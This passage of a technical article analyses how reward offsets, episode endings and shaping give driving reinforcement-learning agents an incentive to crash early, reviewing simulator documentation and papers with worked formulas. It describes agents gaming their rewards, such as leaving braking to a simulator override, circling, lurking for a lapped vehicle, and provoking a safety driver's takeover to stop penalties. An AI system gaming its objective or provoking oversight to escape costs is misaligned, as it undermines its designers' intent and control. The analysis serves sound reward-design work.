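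The first term is the same for every policy. The second is a one-off loss of b/(1 − γ) when the episode ends. An offset therefore has the same effect on the agent's choices as an extra penalty of b/(1 − γ) for every ending. With γ = 0.99, an offset of 0.1 is equivalent to 10 more points for a collision, but also to 10 fewer points for arriving. (If the collision step receives the offset too, the extra penalty is slightly smaller, γb/(1 − γ).)

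### What highway-env's rule gets right and wrong

In a note on highway-env, Farama Foundation warns against negative rewards but also justifies rescaling rewards to the range 0 to 1 by stating that "the optimal policy is invariant by scaling and shifting rewards". These statements conflict, because if shifting rewards never changed the optimal policy, negative rewards would do no harm.

The warning and the claim about scaling are correct, but the claim about shifting is wrong for this simulator. In the Farama Foundation code for the highway task, a crash ends the episode, so the agent can influence how long the episode lasts.

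Before rescaling, the same code gives a car up to 0.4 per decision for speed and up to 0.1 for keeping right, and subtracts 1 for a collision. It then maps the range from −1 to 0.5 onto 0 to 1, so a car that earns nothing for speed or lane, without crashing, receives 0.67 per decision instead of 0.

Ordinary driving never had a negative reward in this task, so the agent had no incentive to crash early under the original rewards. The shift instead makes the agent more cautious, and at γ = 0.99 it has the same effect as raising the collision penalty from 1 to 100 in the original units.

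Suppose a fast driver earns the maximum reward for speed and lane at every decision, including the one on which it crashes, and a slow driver earns nothing but never crashes. With the original rewards and no time limit, the fast driver has the higher return as long as its chance of crashing is below 50% per decision. After the shift, that chance must be below 0.5%. The shift therefore changes the best policy, though few people would object to this change.

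### The general theorems

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, prove the general version of this result for an idealised agent that knows its environment and always maximises expected return. They define death as the point after which the agent receives no observations or rewards and takes no actions. They show that, for such an agent, death is equivalent to entering an absorbing state that gives zero reward forever.

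Two theorems follow. If all rewards are zero or positive, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain immediate death, provided some other action has a value above zero. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. Shifting the reward range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] therefore turns death from the worst outcome into the best, because the reward after death stays at zero while all the others fall.

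The theorems cover only rewards that all have the same sign, and they describe the best policy, not what a learning algorithm will find. They also include no separate penalty for dying. With a collision penalty, the switch happens at a step reward below zero, because the agent will tolerate some loss per step to avoid the penalty.

### The usable range for the step reward

Let r be the net reward per step after any offset, and suppose that the car can drive on indefinitely. It then has three choices:

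- **Crash now:** −P
- **Drive on forever:** r/(1 − γ)
- **Arrive after N steps:** r/(1 − γ) + γᴺ × (G − r/(1 − γ))

Driving on is better than crashing if r/(1 − γ) is greater than −P. Arriving is better than driving on if G is greater than r/(1 − γ), whatever the distance. Together, these conditions give the range

−P(1 − γ) < r < G(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99 and P = G = 10, r must be between −0.1 and 0.1. The table shows the discounted returns for a destination 200 steps away.

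| Net reward per step, r | Crash now | Drive on forever | Arrive after 200 steps | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.15 | −10 | −15 | −11.7 | Crash |
| −0.05 | −10 | −5 | −3.0 | Arrive |
| 0 | −10 | 0 | 1.3 | Arrive |
| 0.05 | −10 | 5 | 5.7 | Arrive |
| 0.15 | −10 | 15 | 14.3 | Drive on |

Near the top of the range, arriving is only slightly better than driving on, so the agent may be slow to learn the difference. Near the bottom, a small increase in losses makes crashing attractive. A value slightly below zero still gives the agent some reason to arrive and stays clear of both ends of the range.

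The lower limit is right for a car that may be stuck behind an obstacle indefinitely, but it is stricter than necessary for a car that is sure to arrive, because the arrival reward makes up for some losses.

Above the upper limit, the agent earns more by idling or circling. Similarly, a simulated bicycle in a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, quoted in University of Toronto lecture slides, rode in circles because it gained reward for heading towards its goal and lost none for heading away.

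When rewards vary from step to step, the lower limit applies to the largest loss the car might suffer indefinitely, and the upper limit to the largest reward it could collect indefinitely without arriving. An offset moves both by the same amount, so it cannot help if they are too far apart. The gap between them has to be smaller than

(P + G)(1 − γ)

In the earlier lane-keeping example, the beginner loses 0.5 per step and the skilled driver 0.02, a gap of 0.48. If that task had a destination, with P = G = 10 and γ = 0.99, the largest allowed gap would be 0.2, so no offset would work. Raising P and G to 25 would widen the allowed range to between −0.25 and 0.25. An offset of 0.26 would then give the beginner −0.24 per step and the skilled driver 0.24. A lane-keeping car on a closed loop never arrives at a destination, so only the lower limit applies.

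The range also narrows as γ approaches 1. With P = G = 10 and γ = 0.999, it is −0.01 to 0.01. At γ = 1 with no time limit, any positive step reward makes endless driving better than arriving, and any negative one makes it worse than crashing.

### A ring-road project that rebuilt its reward

SUMO RL Mixed Traffic's *Reward Redesign*, a page of a software project's documentation, describes an agent that learned to collide early and a new reward designed to prevent this. The project uses the traffic simulator SUMO to train one car to follow a lead vehicle around a single-lane ring road. The lead vehicle changes speed at random. An episode lasts up to 5,000 steps of 0.1 seconds each, according to the project's *Problem Formulation*.

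#### The safety measures tried first

The investigation started with a different fault, in which the agent left the braking to the simulator, SUMO. SUMO has a safety system that overrides commands that would cause a collision. In one recorded drive, it overrode 4,829 of the agent's 4,872 commands, or 99.1%. The agent had learned to request an acceleration of about 1.5 metres per second squared at nearly every step. Three learning algorithms produced variants of this policy.

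The project then switched off the simulator's protection and added three safeguards: a penalty for driving within 5 metres of the vehicle ahead, automatic emergency braking within 2.5 metres, and a penalty of 1 point for a collision. The car began to crash. The emergency braking checked only one step ahead, which was not far enough when the gap closed quickly. The proximity penalty also added to the losses that the car could end by crashing, a drawback the page does not mention.

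A second attempt used a filter to reduce unsafe accelerations before they reached the simulator, and a penalty for close following with a weight that adjusted automatically during training, but the car still collided.

The page traces both failures to the reward. At each step, the program added up a cost J, which consisted of

- the squared difference between each following vehicle's speed and a target of 15 metres per second
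- half the squared error in the car's following distance, with the error capped at 20 metres
- a tenth of the squared acceleration.

The reward was −J/100, so it could never be positive. It averaged about −0.5 per step, which adds up to −2,500 over a full episode. A collision subtracted 1 point. A car that crashed at step 100 avoided losing about 2,400 more points.

The project also tried recording collisions as truncations, but judged that this did not address the incentive to crash.

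#### The new reward

The replacement subtracts the cost from its largest possible value, J_max, and divides by that value:

r = max(J_max − J, 0)/J_max

For four vehicles, the maximum cost is 675 for speed (three followers with an error of 15 metres per second each), 200 for following distance and 0.9 for acceleration, so J_max is 875.9. Each step earns between 0 for the worst possible driving and 1 for perfect driving. A collision also earns 0 and ends the episode. A step with a cost of 50, which used to lose 0.5 points, now earns 0.94.

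In the old units, this adds 8.759 points to the reward for each step, then divides all rewards by 8.759. The task has no destination, so the upper limit on the step reward does not apply.

The project took the idea from a function in the code of EnduRL, another system for controlling cars on a ring road. That function also runs from 0 to 1 and returns 0 after a failure. However, *EnduRL* (Poudel, Li and Heaslip, 2023) describes different rewards for its own agents. One of these is 0.2 times the average speed of all vehicles, minus four times the size of the car's acceleration. At an average speed of 5 metres per second, this reward is negative whenever the car accelerates or brakes by more than 0.25 metres per second squared. The published EnduRL results are therefore not evidence for a reward that is never negative.

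#### Could a fixed collision penalty have worked?

*Reward Redesign* rejects a larger collision penalty because the value required depends on episode length and the scale of the rewards, so no fixed value is robust. The point about episode length doesn't account for discounting. SUMO RL Mixed Traffic's *Algorithms* gives a discount factor of 0.99 for PPO. At a loss of 0.5 per step, the discounted loss from driving on is then at most 50 points, not 2,400, and it is almost the same with 1,000 steps left as with 5,000.

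A penalty of 50 would match the average loss. The penalty would have to exceed 875.9 to cover the worst possible state, in which the car loses 8.759 per step. That figure holds for an episode of any length.

It is also exactly the penalty implicit in the new reward. An offset of 8.759 at γ = 0.99 is equivalent to losing 8.759/0.01 = 875.9 points at a collision. If the learner treats the time limit as a truncation, the old reward with that fixed penalty ranks every policy in the same order as the new one.

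The second half of the argument is correct. The project later raised the weight on speed error from 1 to 5, which under the old reward would have increased the worst loss to 35.8 points per step and the guaranteed penalty to about 3,576. The new reward adjusts automatically because the program calculates J_max from the weights, but the program could calculate a collision penalty the same way.

The new reward has the practical advantage of giving the learner only numbers between 0 and 1, instead of a rare loss of 876 among ordinary losses of 0.5. SUMO RL Mixed Traffic's *PPO Refactoring* describes how even a safety penalty of 100 had already distorted the running estimate that the program used to normalise rewards, which contributed to unstable training.

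#### What the later runs establish

The project eventually trained a car that followed the lead vehicle for about 4,700 steps without crashing, according to SUMO RL Mixed Traffic's *Lagrangian PPO*. By then, the project had changed much more than the reward. The filter against unsafe accelerations was still active and altered 2% to 16% of the car's actions, so it may have prevented collisions that the policy would have caused.

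The rebuilt reward did not by itself produce a good driver. SUMO RL Mixed Traffic's *Lagrangian PPO Reward Tuning* describes an earlier run with positive returns of 500 to 4,000, in which the car hardly accelerated and its following distance swung between 0 and 200 metres. Performance improved after the project set the target speed to the lead vehicle's 20-second average instead of its current speed and fixed the desired distance at 20 metres.

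The car also found a new way to earn reward without following the lead vehicle. It slowed down until that vehicle had gone round the ring and come up behind it, and then earned about 0.76 per step. A penalty for falling too far behind had not stopped this after 400,000 steps, so the project used the filter to enforce a maximum distance. It also changed the reward for a collision to −1, because the program had actually been giving the normal step reward when the car crashed.

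No run changes only the reward, and the documentation gives no collision counts or episode lengths for the phase in which the car crashed early. The arithmetic strongly supports the project's diagnosis, but the observed collisions could also have come from the weak emergency braking or the abruptly changing target speed.

### Rewarding progress along the route

An offset keeps all the penalties and adds a constant to outweigh them. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a reward with almost no subtraction. At each step, the car earns the percentage of the route it completed in that step, so a full route is worth 100 points.

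Minor faults multiply this reward by factors between 0 and 1. For example, the factor for lane position falls from 1 at the lane centre to 0 at the lane marking, and the factor for speeding falls to 0 at 8 km/h above the limit. A forecast collision within the next second halves the reward for the following 500 steps. These factors can reduce the reward to zero but not make it negative, so an agent that drives badly earns little but has no ongoing penalty to escape by crashing.

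If an untrained car cannot avoid a fault and the factor for that fault is zero, the car earns no reward and has nothing to learn from. Jaeger and colleagues therefore keep the factors for such faults above zero. The comfort factor, for example, never falls below 0.5.

Serious faults end the episode. Collisions and running a red light also subtract 1 point. Leaving the road, ignoring a stop sign, straying more than 30 metres from the route and standing still for more than 90 seconds have no further penalty. The 1-point penalty is small so that it does not discourage an untrained agent from driving.

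Under these rules, a car can never gain by crashing early. A stationary car earns 0 per step, a crash scores −1, and any progress scores more than either. For a permanently stuck car, leaving the road and waiting both score 0, so the reward favors neither. Circling is not a problem because the route contains only 100 points.

Discounting makes the deterrent smaller than 100 points. The trained agent averaged 16.4 km/h in tests, and at that speed a car on a 1-kilometre training route earns about 0.046 points per step. At γ = 0.99, a crash in the middle of the route then forfeits about 4.6 points of discounted future reward and incurs the 1-point penalty.

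#### A survival bonus for short scenes

Jaeger and colleagues also trained the agent in nuPlan, a simulator based on recorded traffic, where every scene lasts 15 seconds even if the car completes its route sooner. A car that finished early could earn no more reward, so a crash would lose it little. The trained agents drove aggressively to make quick progress and were less careful to avoid collisions.

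To remedy this, the designers multiplied the route reward by 0.4 and added an offset of 0.4 points for each of the 150 steps. A car can then earn 40 points for its route and 60 for lasting the full scene. At γ = 0.99, a car that crashes immediately loses about 31 discounted points of this bonus.

An offset this large cannot discourage the car from arriving here, because completing the route does not shorten the scene. It could in a task where arrival ends the episode. A car that stands still for 15 seconds gets at most 60 points, while one that completes the route perfectly gets 100.

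#### Results

The main comparison is with Roach, an earlier CARLA agent whose reward adds up separate terms for speed, position and heading. Jaeger and colleagues trained agents with each reward and two sizes of *mini-batch*, the number of recorded steps the learner uses for one update. The scores measure route completion, reduced for every infraction, on a scale from 0 to 100, and are averaged over five training runs.

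| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 | 2 |
| Route completion | 21 | 38 |

The simpler reward performed worse with small mini-batches, probably because it gives the learner less guidance. With larger ones, it slightly outperformed the best Roach result, while the agents trained on the Roach reward got stuck standing still on many routes.

Larger mini-batches made it practical to train on 300 million steps instead of 10 million. The final agent scored 64, compared with 22 for the original Roach and 73 for PDM-Lite, a rule-based system that receives extra information about each test scenario. It hit other vehicles about a seventh as often as Roach did. In nuPlan it scored 91.3 in replayed traffic and 90.6 in traffic that reacts to the car, the best results among the learned systems in the main comparison.

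These figures show that an agent can learn to drive well without negative rewards at every step. Jaeger and colleagues do not report early crashing with either reward, so the figures are not evidence that the reward cured it. Far more training data and several changes to the network and its inputs also contributed to the final scores.

A reward that is never negative can still fail. A second nuPlan agent, which was also given separate rewards for safe distances, comfort and keeping to the speed limit, scored even higher, at 93.9 and 93.1. But in preliminary CARLA experiments the same kind of reward made agents worse, because a stationary car already earns the full reward for all three. This problem doesn't arise in nuPlan because the car starts at the speed of the recorded human driver, so it cannot avoid driving.

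### Why potential-based shaping cannot remove the incentive

Designers often add extra rewards to guide an agent towards its goal, a practice called *reward shaping*. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell identify a form that leaves the best policy unchanged. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, such as a measure of how close the car is to its destination. A step from state s to state s′ then earns the additional reward

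γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

When these terms are added up over an episode of n steps, all the intermediate potentials cancel. As Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping*, set out, the return changes by

γⁿΦ(final state) − Φ(first state)

If every final state has zero potential, only the second term remains. That term is the same for every policy that starts from the same state, so shaping cannot change which policy is best.

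That guarantee is a disadvantage when crashing is the best policy. In the running example, with γ = 0.99, an arrival reward of 10 and a collision penalty of 5, crashing at once scores −5 and arriving scores −7.3. Suppose the designer adds a potential that rises from −10 at the start to 0 at the destination, and correctly sets it to 0 after a collision. Both returns rise by 10, to 5 and 2.7, so crashing still scores 2.3 points more.

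Shaping does not directly help the poor driver from the earlier lane-keeping example either. It lowers the value of a state and of every action in that state by the same amount, Φ(s), so the advantage of crashing stays at 40 points for that driver.

Shaping can change the learner's early estimates. Cipollone and colleagues note that, for Q-learning, it has the same effect as starting from estimates that already include the potential. A good potential could therefore lead an agent to try driving on before it has learned how valuable that is. This helps only if driving on already scores higher than crashing.

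#### A potential that is not zero at the end

If the program does not set the final potential to zero, shaping can create an incentive to crash. Suppose a designer sets the potential to half the car's speed in metres per second to encourage the car in the running example to speed up. The collision penalty is now 8, so arriving is the best choice. The car starts from rest and stops at its destination, where its potential is zero. If it accelerates for 30 steps and crashes at 10 metres per second, its final potential is 5.

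| What the car does | Without shaping | Final potential set to 0 | Final potential left at its last value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives and stops | −7.3 | −7.3 | −7.3 |
| Crashes at once, almost at rest | −8.0 | −8.0 | −8.0 |
| Accelerates for 30 steps, then crashes | −8.5 | −8.5 | −4.9 |

In the last column, the fast crash has the highest return. A positive potential Φ in the final state reduces the collision penalty by γΦ, here from 8 to about 3. Setting the potential to zero in every final state fixes this, a remedy Cipollone and colleagues credit to Grzes. At a true termination, the shaping reward for the last step is then −Φ(s), which cancels what the car gained by speeding up.

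A negative potential left in the final state acts as an extra penalty. For example, adding a constant b to every step's reward is the same as shaping with a potential of −b/(1 − γ) in every state, including the final ones. Setting the final potential to zero would remove this constant's effect on crashing.

Cipollone and colleagues deliberately leave non-zero potentials at the end of an episode because doing so can speed up learning. One learner chooses actions using the shaped rewards, while a second learns from the same experience using the original rewards. They prove that the second learner still converges to the best policy for the original task, so it would learn to crash if the original driving reward favours crashing.

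## Decide what happens after a collision

Designers can also remove the incentive to crash by changing what follows a collision. In most of the examples so far, a collision ended the episode. A simulator can instead let the car drive on, halt it where it is, or remove it from the road while the other cars continue. Whether any of these removes the incentive depends on the reward the car receives afterwards.

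The table applies these rules to the running example, in which the car loses 0.1 per step, is 200 steps from its destination and gains 10 for arriving. The discount factor is 0.99 and the collision penalty is 5. The car collides on its first step, and the penalty replaces the 0.1 loss for that step.

| What happens | Discounted return |
|---|---|
| The car avoids the collision and arrives | −7.3 |
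| The collision ends the episode | −5 |
| The car drives on after the collision and arrives | −12.2 |
| The simulator halts the car, which keeps losing 0.1 per step | −14.9 |
| The simulator halts or removes the car, which then receives zero | −5 |

If the car drives on after a collision, it receives the collision penalty on top of the negative rewards it would have received anyway. Any collision penalty larger than one step penalty then makes crashing worse than not crashing, however long the drive is. If a halted or removed car receives zero reward, its return is the same as if the episode had ended, so the incentive to crash remains even though the simulation keeps running.

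A designer who does not want to simulate a wreck can instead add those later losses, here worth 9.9 points, to the collision penalty.

The per-step penalty after a crash also has to be as large as the per-step loss from driving. In the earlier lane-keeping example, the beginner loses 0.5 per step and the collision penalty is 10. If the car loses only 0.1 per step after it crashes, crashing scores about −20 and driving on scores −50, so the beginner still gains by crashing.

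### When the car drives on but the learner stops counting

Letting the car drive on after a collision removes the incentive to crash only if the learning update includes the negative rewards that follow. Some programs continue the simulation but record each collision as a termination, so the update uses zero for all reward after it.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this arrangement in *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?* for small robots that navigate around obstacles. A robot may collide several times before the simulator resets the scene, but the training data records each collision as a termination with a penalty of 10. The robot otherwise gains reward for approaching its goal and loses reward for moving away, with no step penalty. If one were added, training would again weigh a single collision penalty against a long series of step penalties.

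Honda, Kada and Hosogaya (2026), in *ReBound*, calculate the size of this error for a one-tenth-scale racing car. After a collision, a separate controller backs the car away from the wall, and the learned policy resumes driving. If the learner treats the collision as a termination, it omits

γⁿ × (value of the state after recovery)

where n is the number of steps until recovery is complete. The car earns reward for speed, so this value is normally positive. Leaving it out makes a collision look worse than it is, which Honda and colleagues call a "hidden collision penalty". By the same formula, a negative value would turn the omission into a hidden bonus for crashing.

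Their method counts the value after recovery and discounts it by the time that recovery took. The car receives zero reward during recovery, which is sensible for a reward based on speed but would give a car with step penalties a break from them. The average recovery in one of their simulated tests took 38 steps. For an endless drive with a penalty of 0.1 per step and γ = 0.99, a break of that length makes crashing worthwhile if the collision penalty is below 3.2, compared with the usual break-even penalty of 10. Continuing the step penalty during recovery would remove this remaining incentive to crash.

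### The GPUDrive study

*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* describes the effects of three rules in GPUDrive, a simulator that rebuilds recorded traffic scenes. The study trained up to 64 cars per scene with one shared policy. This is called self-play because the agent learns among copies of itself. Each car has 91 steps, or about nine seconds, to get within two metres of where the recorded driver ended up. It gains 1.0 for reaching this goal and loses 0.75 for a collision and 0.75 for leaving the road, with no step penalty.

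GPUDrive offers three settings for collisions:

- **Ignore:** the car drives on and can collect further penalties. It experiences a wide range of situations, but many of them are useless for learning.
- **Stop:** the car stays where it crashed. This is closest to a real collision, but the other cars then have to learn to drive around the wrecks.
- **Remove:** the car disappears. This is simple, but the agent may rarely reach the later parts of a drive. Early in training, most cars last fewer than ten steps, and the frequent restarts slow the simulator down.

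The study used "ignore" for both training and testing. On 10,000 scenes that the agent had not trained on, 99.8% of cars reached their goals, 0.44% collided and 0.31% left the road. These averages include many cars that started next to their goals. Among cars that had to travel more than two metres, 99.4% reached their goals, 0.5% collided and 0.6% left the road. About 9% of the test scenes contained at least one failure.

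The main danger of "ignore" is the freezing described earlier. To prevent it, the study recommends giving the agent enough positive rewards early in training and varying its actions enough that it finds them.

The weights can also cause a different problem if collisions are ignored. Without discounting, a car that collides once and then reaches its goal scores 0.25, while a parked car scores 0, so the agent may learn to accept one crash in order to arrive. Removing a car after it collides prevents this because the car can no longer reach its goal.

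#### Removal without a penalty

The study also argues for removing crashed cars without any collision penalty. An untrained car then scores zero in almost every episode, so its value estimates cannot become too pessimistic. On such small maps, a car is likely to reach its goal by chance eventually, and training then makes the actions that led there more probable. A crash is still a bad result because the car can no longer earn the 1.0. A racing agent in *Autonomous Vehicle Collision Avoidance With Racing Parameterized Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a similar design, with a large reward for speed and no penalty when a collision ends the episode.

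Removing cars after a collision is safe in GPUDrive because they lose no reward by staying on the road. Even a small step penalty would change that. At the study's discount factor of 0.99, reaching the goal after 91 steps is worth 0.40. If there were no collision penalty, a step penalty above about 0.007 would make immediate removal more rewarding than completing that drive. For an untrained car that reaches its goal in only one drive out of a hundred, the step penalty would have to stay below about a hundredth of that value.

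The study compares the three settings in words, without numbers. The 99.8% result comes from "ignore" with repeated penalties, so it is not evidence for removal.

Zhu and colleagues combine removal with step penalties in *SceneFactory*. Their simulator moves a crashed car to a point 1,000 metres away and sets all its later step rewards to zero, so a car stuck off the road can gain by hitting another vehicle. If the simulator kept subtracting the off-road penalty after removal, the car would gain nothing from the collision.

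### Two self-play designs from 2026

#### The Tartu study: ending only the expensive crashes

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained agents on a map of Tartu, Estonia. The program draws each car its own weights for most reward terms, to produce a mix of careful and reckless drivers. The collision and off-road weights each lie between 0 and 1. A collision subtracts the collision weight multiplied by 1 + 0.1v from the reward, where v is the speed in metres per second. The off-road penalty has the same form.

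A collision ends a car's run only if the car's collision weight is at least 0.5, and hitting the road border ends it only if the car's off-road weight is at least 0.5. Otherwise the car keeps driving. Once the run ends, the car receives no more rewards, which Sisask and colleagues compare to a real drive that stops after a crash.

This threshold also limits the incentive to crash, although they do not give that as a reason for it. If every collision ended the run, a car with a weight of 0.01 could avoid all later losses by taking a penalty of about 0.01 points. Under their rule, such a car has to keep driving, and every crash that ends a run carries a penalty of at least 0.5.

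The paper's main text does not give a discount factor. With γ = 0.99 and the largest weights, the continuing losses compare with that 0.5 as follows:

| What the car does at every step | Loss per step | Loss over an endless drive |
|---|---|---|
| Drives 1 metre from its preferred line | 0.0024 | 0.24 |
| Brakes, accelerates or corners too hard | 0.01 | 1.0 |
| Faces against the direction of its lane | 0.025 | 2.5 |

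Ordinary poor lane-keeping therefore does not make a crash worthwhile. A car facing the wrong way loses 0.5 in a little over two seconds, but turning round stops the loss and lets it collect 0.25 for each waypoint on its route. Crashing is worthwhile only if the car cannot turn round in time or the agent has not yet learned how.

The trained agents show no sign of crashing to end the episode. Cars with very low off-road weights hit the road border most often, but above a weight of 0.25 the frequency is about the same for all cars, with no jump at 0.5, where contact starts to end the run. This evidence is limited because the penalty rises along with the weight, and the data come only from the last tenth of training.

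#### *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*: halting in place

In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) first train an agent that receives the exact positions of cars and roads, then use it to teach a second agent that drives from images. Only the first agent learns from rewards. If a car collides, leaves the road or runs a red light, the simulator sets its speed to zero and leaves it in place as an obstacle for the others. The stopped car still receives observations.

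The time penalty applies only while a car is moving or accelerating, so it stops once the car halts. The rewards for lane position and direction do not require movement, but it is unclear from the description whether a halted car still receives them.

The time penalty is too small for this to matter much. Over a full 20-second episode it adds up to at most 0.001 points, compared with 1 point for reaching the goal. The penalty for leaving the road is a random weight between 0 and 3, so only about one car in 3,000 would have a weight below 0.001. The penalties for harsh acceleration are larger, but a car can avoid them by driving gently. If another team copied the halting rule and raised the time penalty to 0.1 per step, the exemption for stationary cars would create the incentive this design avoids.

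### MetaDrive's configurable endings

MetaDrive's *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information* describes the driving simulator's separate settings for ending an episode when the car hits a vehicle, hits an object, hits a person or leaves the road. If the designer turns off only the collision endings, an agent that is losing reward can still end the episode by driving off the road.

In the standard environment, the car gains 1 point per metre of progress and a small reward for speed. It loses 5 points for crashing or leaving the road and gains 10 for arriving. A stationary car loses nothing, so it has no advantage in crashing to end the episode.

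The documentation's example of a customised reward returns −10 at every step, whatever the car does. The example only demonstrates how to replace the reward function, but with the usual termination conditions enabled, the shortest possible episode would have the highest return.

Another version, SafeMetaDriveEnv, lets the car continue after hitting vehicles or objects. According to the documentation, ending episodes too often in dangerous scenes would make training too hard. The crash penalty replaces the normal reward on every step where the simulator registers a crash. If a car stayed in contact with an obstacle for ten steps, it could lose 50 points for a single collision.

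For recorded traffic scenes, MetaDrive's `no_negative_reward` option, which is on by default, raises any negative driving reward to zero. However, the published code does this before it applies the penalties for crashing and for touching a solid lane line, so the final reward can still be negative. Touching a solid line subtracts 1 point per step, and a crash also subtracts 1. If crashes end the episode, a car that cannot get off the line can therefore lose fewer points by crashing than by continuing to drive.

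### What each rule costs in training

No published experiment appears to compare these rules for a driving agent that loses reward at every step. The closest comparisons measure how quickly or how well agents learn, and none reports whether the agents crash to escape a penalty.

#### Useful and useless data after a crash

Wang and colleagues ran the most direct test of how many collisions to allow. They trained robots with resets after 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 or 50 collisions, with ten runs per setting and the same network, rewards and amount of training throughout. During testing, any collision counted as a failure.

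Allowing two collisions raised the final success rate from 93% to 96% in the training environment and from 74% to 80% in an unfamiliar one. The robots also reached success rates of 50%, 70% and 80% in at least 36.7% fewer training steps. After a collision, they could retry a difficult passage immediately instead of being reset to a different place.

Larger limits helped less, and with a limit of 50 collisions the robots did worse than with an immediate reset. A robot stuck against an obstacle keeps producing almost identical collisions, which take the place of more useful data. To reduce this, Wang and colleagues tried storing a collision only if the robot's heading had changed by at least 3 degrees since the previous one. With this filter, the results depended much less on the limit. At a limit of 50, it discarded 94% of the collisions.

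*Behaviorally Diverse Traffic Simulation via Reinforcement Learning* (2020) allows far more collisions, ending a training episode only after more than 150 or at the time limit. An agent with a step penalty could still end the episode early by crashing, but it would incur the collision penalty 151 times. The collision limit gives little protection if one long contact counts as many collisions but incurs the penalty only once.

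*End-to-End Deep Reinforcement Learning for Lane Keeping Assist* (2016) also found that an agent in a racing simulator learned fastest when the episode continued after the car left the track or got stuck. It compared this with ending the episode for only one of these events and for both. But the study appears to measure learning speed in episodes, and episodes that don't end early contain much more driving, so the agent may not have needed less experience.

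#### Counting the time lost in a crash

Honda and colleagues compared three ways for the learner to treat a collision, all with the same recovery controller. The learner could count no value after the collision, count the later value as if recovery were instant, or discount that value for the recovery time. The table gives the share of test drives that ended in a collision on three simulated tracks, from five training runs per method.

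| What the learner counts after a collision | LabTrack | Moscow Raceway | Oschersleben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% | 87% | 73% |
| Later value, recovery treated as instant | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Later value, discounted for recovery time | 3% | 30% | 33% |

Letting a car continue after a crash can therefore make it reckless if crashing reduces its reward too little. The best method also earned the highest return on all three tracks and did much better on a real track, although the real-track test had only one training run per method.

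Part of the improvement came from also subtracting a running estimate of the average reward from the reward at every step. Without this subtraction, the best method did no better than counting nothing. With a second learning algorithm, the method improved the return on two tracks and lowered it on the third.

One of the control experiments combined the subtraction with treating collisions as terminations. By the earlier formula for reward offsets, subtracting a positive constant should have made crashing more attractive. Instead, the agents collided less than without the subtraction, but on one track they settled on driving at only 0.59 metres per second. The formula shows which behaviour a reward offset favours, but agents may still learn a different one.

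#### Realism

Halting crashed agents is the most realistic rule, but it changes the traffic for the others. In *Visual Swarm Navigation via Deep Reinforcement Learning and Evolutionary Hybrid Design* (2026), a group of trained robots explored about 20 sectors when they could recover from collisions, but only 11 to 14 when each collision turned a robot into a permanent obstacle. The study did not retrain the robots, so they had no chance to adapt to these obstacles.

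A car that keeps driving after a collision can behave in ways no road user would accept. The driving model described in *PlanT 2.0* (2025), which was trained on successful drives, often keeps accelerating after a crash in the CARLA simulator and hits more vehicles. This sometimes improves its score, because forcing its way through lets it resume its route.

Qiu and colleagues do not simulate the physical effects of a collision and only subtract a penalty. They penalize only the car at fault, which they found important for stable training. Without this rule, a careful driver can receive penalties it could not avoid, which lowers its value estimates and makes any way of ending the episode more attractive.

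A reasonable compromise is to let the car have a few collisions before a training episode ends, penalize each separate contact once, and keep applying the per-step penalties throughout. Tests would still count the first collision as a failure.

### When a human supervisor ends the run

In a real car, a safety driver may take over before the car hits anything. This also ends the episode, and it can be easier for the agent to cause than a collision.

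Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, model a supervisor who becomes more likely to intervene as the agent acts. Each action adds a hidden amount to a running total, and the probability of an intervention rises with that total. The agent earns between 0 and 1 at each step and zero after an intervention, so provoking the supervisor can never raise the return.

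A test of the idea used a driving game in which the car earns reward for overtaking. Five people marked 512 moments when they would have stopped the car because of "continual discomfort", and a model trained on these judgments acted as the supervisor. An agent that learned to predict the supervisor's interventions scored 8.3, compared with 7.4 for one that received a fixed penalty for each intervention and 4.9 for one that ignored them.

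Their agent multiplies future reward by its estimated chance of avoiding an intervention. This discourages actions that lead the supervisor to intervene when rewards are positive, but with negative rewards it would favour those actions, because they shrink the expected future losses.

Tennenholtz and colleagues also tried subtracting the estimated costs from the reward at every step. The score rose to 11.8 with the human judgments but fell from 8.7 to 6.0 in a second test, where the supervisor disliked the car collecting coins. Subtracting costs can make the reward negative, which could give the agent a reason to provoke an early end to the episode. They do not report this behaviour, and the lower score may have other causes.

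#### When provoking an intervention pays

Suppose a car loses c points per step on an endless drive. Once it starts to misbehave, the supervisor takes over with probability q at each step, and the intervention subtracts I points on top of that step's penalty. The car gains by provoking the supervisor if I is below cγ/(1 − γ), the same limit as for a collision that also incurs the step penalty. With c = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 9.9. The probability q cancels out, so a slow supervisor reduces the gain but does not remove the incentive.

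The car may also lose reward by misbehaving while it waits for an intervention. If it loses an extra d per step, the limit becomes cγ/(1 − γ) − d/q. With d = 0.2 and a 5% chance of intervention per step, provoking an intervention increases the car's return only if the intervention penalty is below 5.9. With a 1% chance, it never does, because the car loses too much while waiting.

In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) avoided the problem on a real road by rewarding forward speed. Their small electric car learned to follow a lane on a 250-metre stretch, with a safety driver who took over when it left the lane and could not recover. After each intervention, the agent lost the reward for the distance it could still have covered, so the reward function did not need a separate penalty for interventions.

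They considered the usual alternative, minimising distance from the lane centre, but rejected it because it depends too much on human intuition. It would also have made the reward negative. The safety driver returned the car to the lane centre after every intervention, so an agent penalised for being off-centre could have stopped the penalties by drifting far enough to force a takeover.

Safety drivers sometimes intervene for reasons unrelated to the agent's driving, such as another driver needing the road. Kendall and colleagues gave the safety driver an "undo" command that deletes such an episode and restores the earlier policy. The command matters more when rewards are negative, because an unrelated intervention then raises the return and reinforces whatever the car was doing.

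## Program episode endings and time limits correctly

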